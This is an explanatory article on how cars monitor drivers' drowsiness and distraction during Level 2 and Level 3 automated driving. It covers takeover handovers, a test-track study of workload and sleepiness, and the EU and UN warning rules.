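# Car interfaces that monitor the driver and manage attention during automated driving

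## Automated driving, driver state and two ways to design for it

In automated driving, software steers a car and controls its speed for minutes or hours at a stretch. Most cars with this ability still need a person behind the wheel, because the software works only on some roads and in some weather and situations. That person has little to do for long periods and then has to take control of the moving car, sometimes at short notice.

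People do this job badly, usually because they get sleepy, their minds wander, or they become absorbed in a phone. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term *driver state* for the driver's current alertness, workload (how much mental capacity a task demands) and direction of attention. Carmakers and researchers have built interfaces that deal with bad driver states using sounds, screens, coloured light, vibrating seats and the timing of the car's messages. Some of these interfaces measure the driver's state and react to it, while others treat every driver alike and try to prevent bad states from developing. It is unclear which approach serves drivers better, and most of the evidence comes from small experiments in simulators and on test tracks.

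### What the driver must do at Level 2 and Level 3

The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021) by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Handovers between car and driver mostly involve Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, the automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times, spot and react to hazards, and decide when it is sensible to have the system on. According to the SAE table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver takes over the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it, even without a warning.

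At Level 3 the automation drives by itself under set conditions, for example on a motorway in slow traffic and daylight. The driver may do *non-driving tasks*, such as reading or watching a video, but must take over when the car signals. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". They need not watch the road but must be fit to drive again soon, so they must not sleep. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone's help, so the driver's readiness matters much less.

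The UN rule on Level 2 systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, makes the same distinction. It describes these systems as supporting but never replacing the driver, and the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. Under the rule, only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver disengage from driving.

The term "hands-free" blurs the difference between Level 2 and Level 3. In a hands-free Level 2 car, drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. A Level 3 car is "eyes-off", so the driver can look away while the system is driving. Drivers of the two cars may sit in much the same posture but have quite different duties. Labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" do not make this clearer. They are marketing terms for Level 2 systems that do more, and are not part of the SAE scale.

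### What is on sale in December 2026

Carmakers are selling hands-free Level 2 systems. General Motors has Super Cruise, and BMW's Highway Assistant will reach 21 countries by the end of the year (Boeriu, 2026, *BMW Hands-Free Driving Expands To 21 Countries And 360,000 Kilometers*). Mercedes will start an early-access programme for selected owners in California in December and plans to reach the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Its drivers may take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on certain highways (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*). The same package includes a mode for city streets, where drivers keep their hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

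Mercedes and BMW, by contrast, have dropped Level 3 from recent models. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in late 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. Neither the S-Class launched in January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The option had cost German buyers 5,000 to 9,000 euros and worked only in narrow conditions, chiefly motorway traffic jams in good weather. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW has also left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues.

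China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One is a Changan sedan limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain Chongqing expressways, and the other is an Arcfox limited to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing (China Daily, *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*). In October 2026 they were still the only two; designated fleets ran them, and private buyers could not get one (新浪汽车 [Sina Auto], 2026, *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售*). Volkswagen has a test permit in the city of Hefei and aims to deliver Level 3 cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). A mandatory Chinese safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechNode, 2026, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*). General Motors plans its first eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026,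 *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Until then, most people who encounter the problem of the idle driver will do so at Level 2, where they are supposed to be watching the road.

### One handover, from request to stable driving

Suppose a driver is watching a film on the centre screen while the car drives at Level 3 on a motorway. The lane markings disappear at roadworks ahead, and the system cannot handle that.

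The handover begins with a *takeover request*, the car's signal that the driver must resume control. Usually this is a chime and a symbol on the dashboard, sometimes with a vibrating seat. The *time budget* starts to run: the time between the request and the point at which the automation can no longer cope, in this case the start of the roadworks. At the same moment the film stops. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations approval rules for Level 3 lane keeping, requires the car to suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the request. (A film on the driver's own phone keeps playing.)

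The driver now has several overlapping tasks. They must notice and understand the signal, look from the screen to the road, put down a laptop or a sandwich, take hold of the wheel and find the pedals. Meanwhile they must work out what is happening outside, such as which lane the car is in, how fast it is going and whether there is a lorry alongside. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge *situation awareness*, and a driver who has been watching a film has very little of it. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, in which situation awareness consists of perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next.

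*Takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action, such as a turn of the wheel or a press on the brake. What remains of the time budget is the *takeover buffer*:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Suppose the time budget is 10 seconds. A driver who first acts after 4 seconds has a buffer of 6. A sleepy driver who needs 8 seconds has 2 left to deal with the roadworks. A driver who needs 12 has a buffer of minus 2, so the automation reaches its limit before anyone takes over. The UN rules require the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly, according to the introduction reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site. Stopping is much better than continuing past the automation's limit, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard.

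The handover continues after the driver's first control action. A startled driver can grab the wheel almost by reflex, without knowing what the traffic is doing, and so record a short takeover time. The driver then makes corrections, and the car may wander in its lane or slow down unnecessarily while the driver is still checking the mirrors. Manual driving is stable once these corrections are no larger than usual. Takeover time is therefore a poor measure on its own, and it helps to know how the driver steered and braked afterwards.

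Laboratory work on task switching suggests that fatigue may make handovers harder. Yu and colleagues (2021), in an experiment that Hinss and colleagues review, had 33 people work for a long time on a task whose rule sometimes changed. As time went on, people reacted more slowly and less accurately, and rule changes impaired their performance more. Lorist and colleagues (2000) did not find that fatigue increased the effect of switching on performance. They did find that people reacted faster to a switch when they had longer to prepare for it, which supports asking drivers early to take over. Neither experiment involved driving, and going from watching a film to driving at speed on a motorway is a much bigger switch than either tested.

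At Level 2 the sequence can be far shorter. The driver may be the first to notice that something is wrong, without a takeover request or a guaranteed time budget. The time available to respond then depends on how closely the driver was watching.

### Drowsiness, passive fatigue, underload, overload and distraction

*Drowsiness* is the urge to sleep. It comes from lost sleep, the time of day and sitting for a long time, and it shows in slow blinks, drooping eyelids and eventually brief lapses into sleep. Researchers often ask people to rate their own drowsiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which has nine points from very alert to fighting sleep. A loud tone may rouse a drowsy driver for a while, but it doesn't reduce the need for sleep. The useful responses are a break, an early handover while the driver can still manage one, or a stop.

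*Passive fatigue* is caused by monotony and having too little to do, rather than by exertion or lost sleep. A well-rested person can develop it on an empty motorway in the middle of the morning. Ordinary mental fatigue has roughly the opposite cause, which Hinss and colleagues identify as continuous cognitive effort. A quiet cabin suits a driver tired by three hours of city traffic, who needs less to do, but it will worsen the fatigue of a driver who has spent three hours watching the car drive itself. That driver may well become more alert with more to do.

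*Mental underload* means workload so low that attention and performance suffer. It is easily confused with passive fatigue because one often leads to the other. Underload depends on the demands of the moment and can begin within minutes of switching the automation on, while passive fatigue builds up over time and may outlast the monotony. Both seem to get worse as the automation takes over more of the work. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) reports that people on a test track were sleepier at Level 3 than when driving by hand.

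*Overload* is the opposite case, in which the task demands more than the driver can give. A handover in heavy rain with three simultaneous warnings can overload a driver within seconds, even one who was underloaded a moment before. The interface should then present fewer messages, simplify its instructions and allow more time, because another alert would add to the load. Hinss and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where numerous alarms hindered operators who were trying to limit the damage.

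A driver affected by *distraction* may have normal alertness and workload, but their attention is on something other than the road. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were awake and busy, but all of them became absorbed in a faulty light bulb and failed to notice that the aircraft was losing height. A distracted driver needs to be redirected, for example by a cue that leads their eyes to the road or by interrupting a video they are watching. Whether distraction is a fault depends on the level of automation. A driver who reads messages at Level 2 is neglecting the job, but at Level 3 they are using the car as its maker intended until it requests a takeover.

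Hinss and colleagues review two studies that help clarify these differences. Holtzer and colleagues (2010) had people perform an attention test for a long period. Their ability to direct attention deliberately declined, but their involuntary attention, the kind captured by a sudden noise or flash, held up. If that carries over to cars, a tired Level 2 driver loses the ability that supervision depends on, while a tired Level 3 driver might still notice a loud chime. Dorrian and colleagues (2007) put professional train drivers through two simulated eight-hour shifts. At moderate fatigue, the drivers took unnecessary actions, such as braking more than they had to. When extremely fatigued, however, they mostly failed to do things they should have done, and missing a takeover request would be an error of this kind.

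### Signals that reveal driver state

A *driver monitoring system*, usually a driver-facing camera with software, estimates drowsiness or attention from outward signs, because no sensor measures either directly. Researchers can use more instruments than carmakers can.

| Signal | What it indicates | Once the car steers |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid closure | Drowsiness, through slow blinks and lids that stay mostly shut | Still useful; sunglasses or a downward look can mislead the camera |
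| Gaze | Where the driver is looking, and so distraction | Still useful, though looking away is legitimate at Level 3 |
| Head pose | Rough direction of attention; nodding points to advanced drowsiness | Still useful, especially when the camera cannot find the eyes |
| Heart rate | Arousal and effort, mixed up with stress, exercise and coffee | Still useful, unless the sensor sits in the steering wheel |
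| Steering and lane position | Drowsiness or distraction, through long pauses, abrupt corrections and drifting | Useless, because the software is doing the steering |
| EEG (electrical activity of the brain) | Fatigue and mental workload | Still useful, but needs electrodes on the scalp |

Losing steering as a signal of the driver's state matters because cars already have a sensor for the angle of the wheel. A driver who makes no small corrections for several seconds and then jerks the wheel is probably unwell, but under automation the software does the steering. Speed also stops reflecting the driver's state once cruise control regulates it. A touch sensor in the rim still shows whether a hand is on the wheel, but a sleeping driver's hand can rest there too, and in hands-free driving there may be no hand to detect. Heart sensors can fail for the same reason. Figalová and colleagues cite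 a 2014 detection method that uses an electrocardiogram sensor on the steering wheel, which works only while the driver is holding it.

Production cars therefore rely on the camera. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, over about a minute, that the eyelids cover most of the pupil. It takes that long because a single blink doesn't indicate drowsiness. Gaze tracking is faster and can detect within a few seconds that a driver is staring at a phone, but it misses a driver who is daydreaming while looking straight at the road.

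EEG measures brain activity more directly than the other signals do. Figalová and colleagues report that most studies find that alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles per second) over the front of the head rises with fatigue, and theta activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) rises with mental workload. Few drivers will wear an electrode cap for everyday driving, so researchers mainly use EEG in experiments to check conclusions drawn from other signals and people's own ratings.

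Driver state is also harder for the software to estimate at Level 3. At Level 2, it can check the driver against a fixed standard of keeping their eyes on the road. A Level 3 driver may look anywhere, so the software must estimate whether they could drive properly some seconds from now. A driver absorbed in a novel and one about to fall asleep over it may hold their heads at the same angle. The European rules on drowsiness warnings try to settle how accurate detectors must be.

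### Adaptive and prophylactic design

An *adaptive design* is an interface that changes its behavior when it detects a change in driver state. Hinss and colleagues give a similar everyday example, a phone that switches its display to night mode automatically. The phone responds to conditions such as the time of day, whereas an adaptive car interface has to respond to the driver's state. It might shake the seat when the driver's eyelids droop, or issue a takeover request earlier to a driver engrossed in a game.

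Hinss and colleagues distinguish adaptive systems from *adaptable* ones, in which the user decides when to change the settings. They think adaptive systems are better for responding to mental state, because adaptable ones depend on users judging their own state accurately. A driver who is nodding off, for example, is unlikely to recognise it and change the settings.

A *prophylactic design* acts on every driver to prevent a bad state from arising, without detecting anything. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to preventing disease. Many cash machines return the card before paying out the money, so that hardly anyone leaves the card behind, and they do this for every customer without detecting who is forgetful. In a car, a strip of coloured light that always shows how well the automation is working would be prophylactic, and so would a light task given to every driver on a dull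 stretch of road. The UN rule about suspending displays is also prophylactic, because it stops the film for every driver, including those who have already looked up.

Figalová and colleagues argue for "a prophylactic approach" to these interfaces, reasoning that designers should first understand what drivers experience while monitoring an automated car. Yet much of what they recommend is adaptive, including interfaces that adjust to the driving context and a monitoring system that detects inattention and engages the driver before a handover. The two approaches are compatible, but they fail in different ways, and because customers will tolerate only so much annoyance, a carmaker has to decide how much to rely on each.

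An adaptive design can be no better than its detection, and a drowsy driver it misses gets no help. False alarms are likely to be more common than misses, because most drivers are awake most of the time. If a driver is drowsy for 50 of 1,000 minutes of automated driving, a detector that classifies each minute separately, catches 80 per cent of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others will give 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. About seven in ten alerts would be false. Raising the detector's alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more drowsy minutes.

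A drowsiness monitor may also act late. Eyelids droop after drowsiness has set in, and the software needs a minute or so of drooping to detect drowsiness reliably. If the driver has only a few seconds to take over, an alert that arrives with the takeover request comes too late to prevent anything. Designers can use earlier signs, but these are fainter, so the problem of false alarms returns. Drivers may also come to rely on the car to wake them. Hinss and colleagues cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted its automatic navigation for more than 24 hours until the ship ran aground.

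A prophylactic design avoids the detection problem and can start before anything has gone wrong. However, it acts on every driver. Alert drivers also have to put up with the light or the task, and it may overload drivers who already have plenty to think about. Because the design does not monitor the driver, it also continues unchanged if the driver falls asleep despite it.

Drivers may also stop noticing a constant cue. Hinss and colleagues describe *alert fatigue*, a loss of sensitivity to safety alerts after repeated exposure, which researchers have demonstrated in health care, mining and construction. A constant cue in a car seems likely to cause it, although an adaptive system with many false alarms could too. The effect should grow over weeks of commuting, so an experiment that tests each person for a single afternoon will tend to overstate the benefits of a prophylactic design.

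A fair test would give similar drivers the same stretch of automated driving and the same time budget, with an adaptive interface, a prophylactic one or neither. It would compare takeover buffers and driving quality afterwards, and measure how much each design burdened drivers who had been alert throughout.

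## The test-track experiment on fatigue and low workload at Level 3

Most experiments on sleepy or underloaded drivers take place in simulators, where participants know they cannot crash. Researchers at Ulm University and Bosch, the German car-parts maker, used a real car on a closed track instead. Each participant drove it by hand, supervised it at Level 2 and rode in it at Level 3.

The team described the experiment in two papers. In a four-page conference paper, Figalová and colleagues call for a prophylactic approach and report what they call preliminary findings from 23 drivers. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account with 30 drivers, who probably include those 23, and refers readers to the conference paper for the sleepiness ratings.

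### Three rides on an old runway

The car was a Volkswagen Golf that followed a preset route by GPS. It drove loops of about 2 km on the landing strip of a former military airfield near Stuttgart, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat. None of the participants had used an automated car before. Each wore a cap with 32 EEG electrodes and took three rides of about 17 minutes, in an order that varied from person to person.

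On the manual ride, participants kept to those speeds themselves. Before the Level 2 ride, the researchers told them to supervise the car constantly and to intervene if it failed. Before the Level 3 ride, the researchers told them that the car would request help in advance if it needed any, and that they could relax and enjoy the ride until then. The car made no requests during that ride.

The car took the same path at the same speed on both automated rides, with one exception. About seven minutes into the Level 2 ride, the safety driver triggered a fault that made the car drift slowly to the right. Six of the 30 participants missed it, although they had been told minutes earlier to watch the car constantly, and the safety driver had to steer back into the lane.

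Headphones played a sound roughly every second and a half on all three rides. Most were beeps, and some were noises such as laughter or a helicopter. Participants could ignore them; the researchers wanted to see how the brain responded.

After each ride, participants drove the car back to the starting point by hand and filled in two questionnaires, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and the NASA Task Load Index. The Task Load Index measures workload through ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, satisfaction with one's own performance, effort and frustration.

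### Workload and sleepiness

The table gives the short paper's results. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Omega squared (ω²) estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from the type of ride.

| Measure | Difference between rides | Cohen's *d* | ω² |
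|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | Lower at Level 3 than in manual driving | 0.69 | 0.070 |
| Workload rating | Lower at Level 3 than at Level 2 | 0.54 | 0.070 |
| Sleepiness rating | Higher at Level 3 than in manual driving | 0.41 | 0.019 |
| Frontal theta power | Lower at Level 3 than in manual driving | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Frontal alpha power | Higher at Level 3 than in manual driving | 0.41 | 0.021 |

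The workload result is the most reliable. It also appears in the 30-driver analysis, where the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is larger (*d* = 0.83) and that between manual driving and Level 3 is about the same (*d* = 0.70). Mental demand averaged 7.4 at Level 2, 6.8 in manual driving and 3.8 at Level 3. These drivers found supervising the car at Level 2 about as demanding as driving it, and Level 3 much easier than either.

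The sleepiness result is weaker. Drivers rated themselves 0.83 points sleepier on a nine-point scale after the Level 3 ride than after the manual one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.41 means that a random Level 3 ride would leave its driver sleepier than a random manual ride about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The *p*-values, 0.044 for the three rides together and 0.039 for this pair, are just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 23 people, a few different ratings might have pushed them above it.

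Figalová and colleagues write in their abstract that sleepiness was higher at Level 3 than in both Level 2 and manual driving, but their results section reports a difference only between Level 3 and manual driving. Both brain measures also show only that difference, so self-rated workload is the only measure in the short paper that differed between Level 2 and Level 3.

Participants rated their sleepiness after driving manually back to the start, which could have roused someone who had been dozing a minute earlier. If so, the true difference at the end of the Level 3 ride was larger than 0.83.

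### What the brain measures are taken to show

The researchers measured theta and alpha power at one electrode on the midline at the front of the head. They took lower theta at Level 3 as a sign of low mental workload and higher alpha as a sign of fatigue and drowsiness. Both interpretations have support in the literature, but each signal can also indicate other things.

Theta is ambiguous because fatigue affects it too. According to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a paper on physiological measures of cognitive load, theta over the middle of the frontal cortex rises with mental load, sleepiness and prolonged concentration. Other things being equal, sleepy Level 3 drivers should therefore have shown more theta, but theta fell. Either the drop in workload outweighed the effect of sleepiness, or the drivers were not very sleepy.

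Higher alpha can come from boredom as well as fatigue. *Measuring Correlates of Mental Workload During Simulated Driving Using cEEGrid Electrodes* links it to both mental fatigue and withdrawn attention, which is typical when people find a task monotonous. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) describes experiments in which alpha was higher and theta lower when the load was lighter and people had spent less time on the task. The Level 3 drivers showed the same combination, which a wide-awake person with nothing to do might produce.

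The rise in alpha and the fall in theta are also not fully independent. The researchers analysed relative power, which is each band's share of the total. When alpha's share rises, the combined share of the other bands must fall, so the rise in alpha may account for part of the fall in theta.

Alpha at least gives consistent results across drives. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, recorded 71 people on American highways on four occasions, each time in a different Level 2 car. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between occasions, alpha scored 0.96 and reaction time in a button-pressing task scored 0.69. But alpha, heart rate and reaction time correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests that they reflect different aspects of mental demand. Agreement between a questionnaire and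 an EEG band is therefore useful evidence, and the Ulm experiment found such agreement when comparing manual driving with Level 3.

An unexpected noise produces a small voltage peak over the front of the head, called the P3a, about 300 milliseconds later. The researchers expected the sounds played through headphones, such as a helicopter noise, to produce a larger peak at Level 3 than in manual driving, because an idle brain would have more capacity to process them. But the peak was largest in manual driving, at 1.44 microvolts, compared with 1.05 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3. Earlier simulator studies had found larger peaks in automated driving than in manual driving.

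Figalová and colleagues suggest that drivers pay attention to outside sounds because they need them to drive, and stop once the car takes over. They concede that their data cannot distinguish this from another explanation, that some mental load left less capacity for the sounds. First-time passengers may also have been too absorbed by the car to notice much else. But if a small P3a meant high load, the Level 3 ride would have been among the most taxing of the three, and drivers rated it the easiest. The first explanation fits the ratings better. Withdrawn attention is also more worrying for handovers than a modest rise in sleepiness, because a driver who has stopped listening to the road has more to catch up on.

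### Whether Level 3 itself made the difference

People rated their workload lower when the researchers told them they could relax, even though the car's software and behaviour were the same. Changing the instruction is a reasonable way to create the difference between Levels 2 and 3 on a track, because the levels differ in what the driver has to do. But the experiment partly measured the effect of the instruction rather than of automation, and owners of real cars learn their role from advertising, a manual and months of experience. Some Level 2 drivers relax when they should not, and some new Level 3 owners probably watch the road anxiously.

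The staged fault also complicates the comparison between Level 2 and Level 3, because it made the Level 2 ride more eventful and nothing comparable happened at Level 3. The fault may have kept people awake and raised their ratings for frustration and effort. Comparing Level 3 with manual driving avoids this problem, but manual drivers also had to steer and use the pedals, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of not having to supervise.

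The Level 3 drivers also had no other task, whereas many owners would watch a film or answer messages. Circling a runway at 50 km/h, with nothing to read and beeps in their ears, may have made them feel underloaded. The result applies to Level 3 drivers who do nothing, and simulator studies that compare drowsiness with and without tasks are a better guide to other drivers.

The Ulm rides lasted seventeen minutes, which is short for a study of fatigue. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* started from the hypothesis that low workload takes about 40 minutes to produce passive fatigue, and recorded EEG for an hour from 48 drivers in a simulator. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) summarizes the results: alpha did not differ overall between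 manual and Level 2 driving, but it was higher at Level 2 after 40 minutes. If Level 3 follows a similar course, the Ulm rides ended before most of the fatigue could develop, so they are better evidence of underload than of passive fatigue.

Finally, no participant had to take over, so the experiment did not record takeover time or driving afterwards. It therefore cannot show whether a sleepiness difference of 0.83 points matters when the car requests a takeover. This gap is common in the field. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a literature review, lists the lack of real-world driving experiments among the limitations of existing studies.

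### Evidence from other tracks and roads

Many more studies have measured workload at Level 2, and their results mostly match those from the Ulm drivers. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving (standardised difference 0.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). They also describe two studies on real roads, with 71 and 30 drivers, in which neither frontal theta nor alpha at the back of the head differed between the two modes. Drivers did look away from the road more at Level 2, so their attention can change even when their workload does not.

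Monitoring the automation can even add to the driver's cognitive load. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019), in *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, had 16 people, half of them Tesla owners and half new to such automation, drive a Tesla on Dutch motorways and press a button whenever they heard a tone. With the automation on, the drivers responded 38 milliseconds later on average. The delay was 64 milliseconds in busy traffic around Amsterdam and 13 on a quiet, straight motorway. The owners nonetheless rated automated driving 23 points less demanding than manual driving on a 100-point scale, while the newcomers rated the two about the same, as the newcomers at Ulm did.

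Slow reactions can also be a sign of underload, but Stapel and colleagues rejected that explanation because the delay was greatest in the busiest traffic and did not grow with time, and because automation had no measurable effect on sleepiness. Their argument is persuasive for people who are really watching the road, as these drivers were. They were repeatedly told to stay attentive and had an instructor beside them. The argument has little bearing on a Level 3 driver who is allowed to stop watching.

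In the Dutch study, drivers' sleepiness ratings were 0.88 points higher on the quiet motorway than on the busy one, whether or not the automation was on. This difference was about as large as the one between manual driving and Level 3 on the German test track in Ulm.

Evidence on Level 3 outside simulators is scarce. Vasta and Biondi left Level 3 out of their analysis partly because they could find only one on-road experiment comparing it with manual driving. Figalová and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Várhelyi and colleagues, who compared the two on a German motorway and found no difference in perceived workload. The Ulm team attributes the conflict with its own main finding to the setting. That is plausible, since real traffic gives even an idle driver something to watch or worry about, but it also means the low workload on the track may not carry over to motorways.

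Figalová and colleagues cite another test-track study, *Driver drowsiness in automated and manual driving* (Kundinger, Riener and Sofra, 2020), as earlier evidence that automated driving makes people drowsier. In a study with longer rides, *(Over)Trust in Automated Driving*, Kundinger, Wintersberger and Riener had 30 people from two age groups ride for 45 minutes at Level 2 on a real track to find out whether trust in the car affects drowsiness. A Level 3 ride of that length, with and without a film to watch, would answer many of the questions the Ulm experiment leaves open.

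### The argument for a prophylactic approach

Figalová and colleagues call for prophylactic design in three sentences of their short paper's introduction. They write that detecting the driver's state is crucial for adaptive interfaces, but that designers should still use a prophylactic approach if interfaces are to be safe, desirable and acceptable. They conclude that researchers must therefore understand what drivers experience while monitoring an automated car. They use the word "prophylactic" once, without defining it or giving an example.

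The passage has two possible meanings. The stronger is prevention without detection, as in the same group's light display, which shows every driver how reliable the automation is. The weaker is that designers should study drivers before they design anything. The third sentence supports the weaker meaning, which hardly anyone would dispute, including people who build drowsiness cameras.

The experiment gives the stronger meaning some indirect support. If the Level 3 role itself lowers workload in most people within 17 minutes, a carmaker can predict low workload from the situation and act without measuring the driver. The argument is weaker for sleepiness, because the ratings for the different rides overlapped so much that many drivers would receive a remedy they did not need. The researchers tested neither kind of interface, so their data cannot show that prevention works, or that it works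 better than detection.

Like the short paper, the longer one mostly recommends interfaces that "dynamically adapt to drivers' current needs". It also proposes managing drivers' expectations through advertising and training, especially for Level 2. Although this is not an interface, it is the most clearly preventive measure in either paper, because it would reach every driver before the first trip and needs no sensor.

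## The European rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires carmakers to fit two warning systems, one for drowsiness and one for distraction. The drowsiness warning has been compulsory in new models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. The distraction warning became compulsory in new models on 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), and in every new car in July 2026. The same rules apply to vans, lorries and buses.

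| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Switches on above 70 km/h and must work from 65 to 130 km/h | Switches on above 20 km/h |
| Trigger | Level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale; carmakers may choose level 7 | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
| Signals | Visual and acoustic, or another kind | Visual, plus sound, vibration or both |
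| Switching off | Carmakers may let drivers silence the warnings, and the system may then deactivate itself | Drivers can switch off the warnings or the whole system |
| Data | No biometric identification; only data the system needs | The same |
| Test | Carmaker's trial with at least 10 people | Authority's spot check with at least one driver |

### When the warnings sound

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a warning at level 8 of a nine-point scale, described as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". Level 7 is sleepy without that effort, so a driver who has gone from alert to sleepy over an hour may not have heard a warning. Carmakers may show gentler information earlier, but they don't have to.

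Carmakers must infer drowsiness at least partly from how the person drives. The signs the Commission lists are fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and more wandering within the lane. Carmakers can add physiological measures as support. This approach suits manual driving on a marked, multi-lane road in decent weather, which is all the rules require the system to handle. Once the automation steers, a system built to the legal minimum loses its main evidence. The drowsiness rules do not mention automated driving, and they let carmakers define situations in which the system turns itself off.

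The distraction warning depends on where the driver is looking. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define a zone that lies, roughly, more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, including the driver's lap, the footwell and much of the centre console. At 130 km/h, a car travels 126 metres in the 3.5 seconds that the driver may look at this zone before the warning. At 49 km/h, where the limit is still six seconds, it travels 82 metres. Carmakers may add another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared to the authorities.

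The zone excludes the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them. A driver can therefore stare out of the side window, or at a phone held up against the windscreen, without triggering the compulsory warning. The time limit applies to a single long glance, so someone who looks at a phone for three seconds, at the road for one second and then at the phone again can continue indefinitely without a warning, unless the carmaker counts such a short look at the road as part of the same glance. Carmakers may go further than the minimum on both points.

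Both warnings may grow stronger if the driver does not respond. The distraction warning can continue until the driver looks up, while the drowsiness system may treat better driving as a sign that the driver has noticed the warning. The rules also let carmakers adapt the distraction warning to earlier events, the driver's behaviour, the road or the weather.

After a driver silences the warnings, both systems normally return to full operation the next time the car starts. A driver who finds the warnings annoying therefore has to silence them on nearly every trip.

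Similar rules are spreading beyond the EU. In March 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation modelled on the EU's distraction warning, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

### What driver cameras may record

A camera that checks a driver's gaze films the driver's face for the whole trip. The European Commission expressly allows the distraction system to use camera data but forbids it to identify anyone, for example from facial images. The drowsiness rules also exclude facial recognition in normal operation.

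Both systems may continuously record and keep only the data they need to function, within what the rules call a closed loop. The General Safety Regulation also bars third parties from accessing these data and requires the systems to delete them immediately after processing. These limits cover the two warning systems. If a carmaker uses the same camera for something else, such as recognising the owner and adjusting the seat, the EU's general data-protection law governs that use.

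The ban on identification slightly reduces accuracy. A system that cannot recognise a returning driver's face cannot use it to look up how that person normally blinks or sits, so it has to relearn this or get it another way, such as from a profile that the driver selects. The distraction system may take up to a minute of driving to calibrate. The drowsiness system may take longer, and the approval test excludes up to 30 minutes of results while the system learns.

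UNECE also requires Level 3 cars to carry a data storage system that investigators can use to establish how the driver and the automation interacted. The automation may not start unless this system is working.

### What the car must check while it is steering

UN rules set further requirements for cars with automation. For Level 2, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. If a driver looks away and does not look back, the car must respond no later than this:

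| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 seconds | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, the car covers 650 metres in those 18 seconds. If the car has to start such a stop more than once because the driver doesn't respond, it must block the Level 2 system for the rest of the trip.

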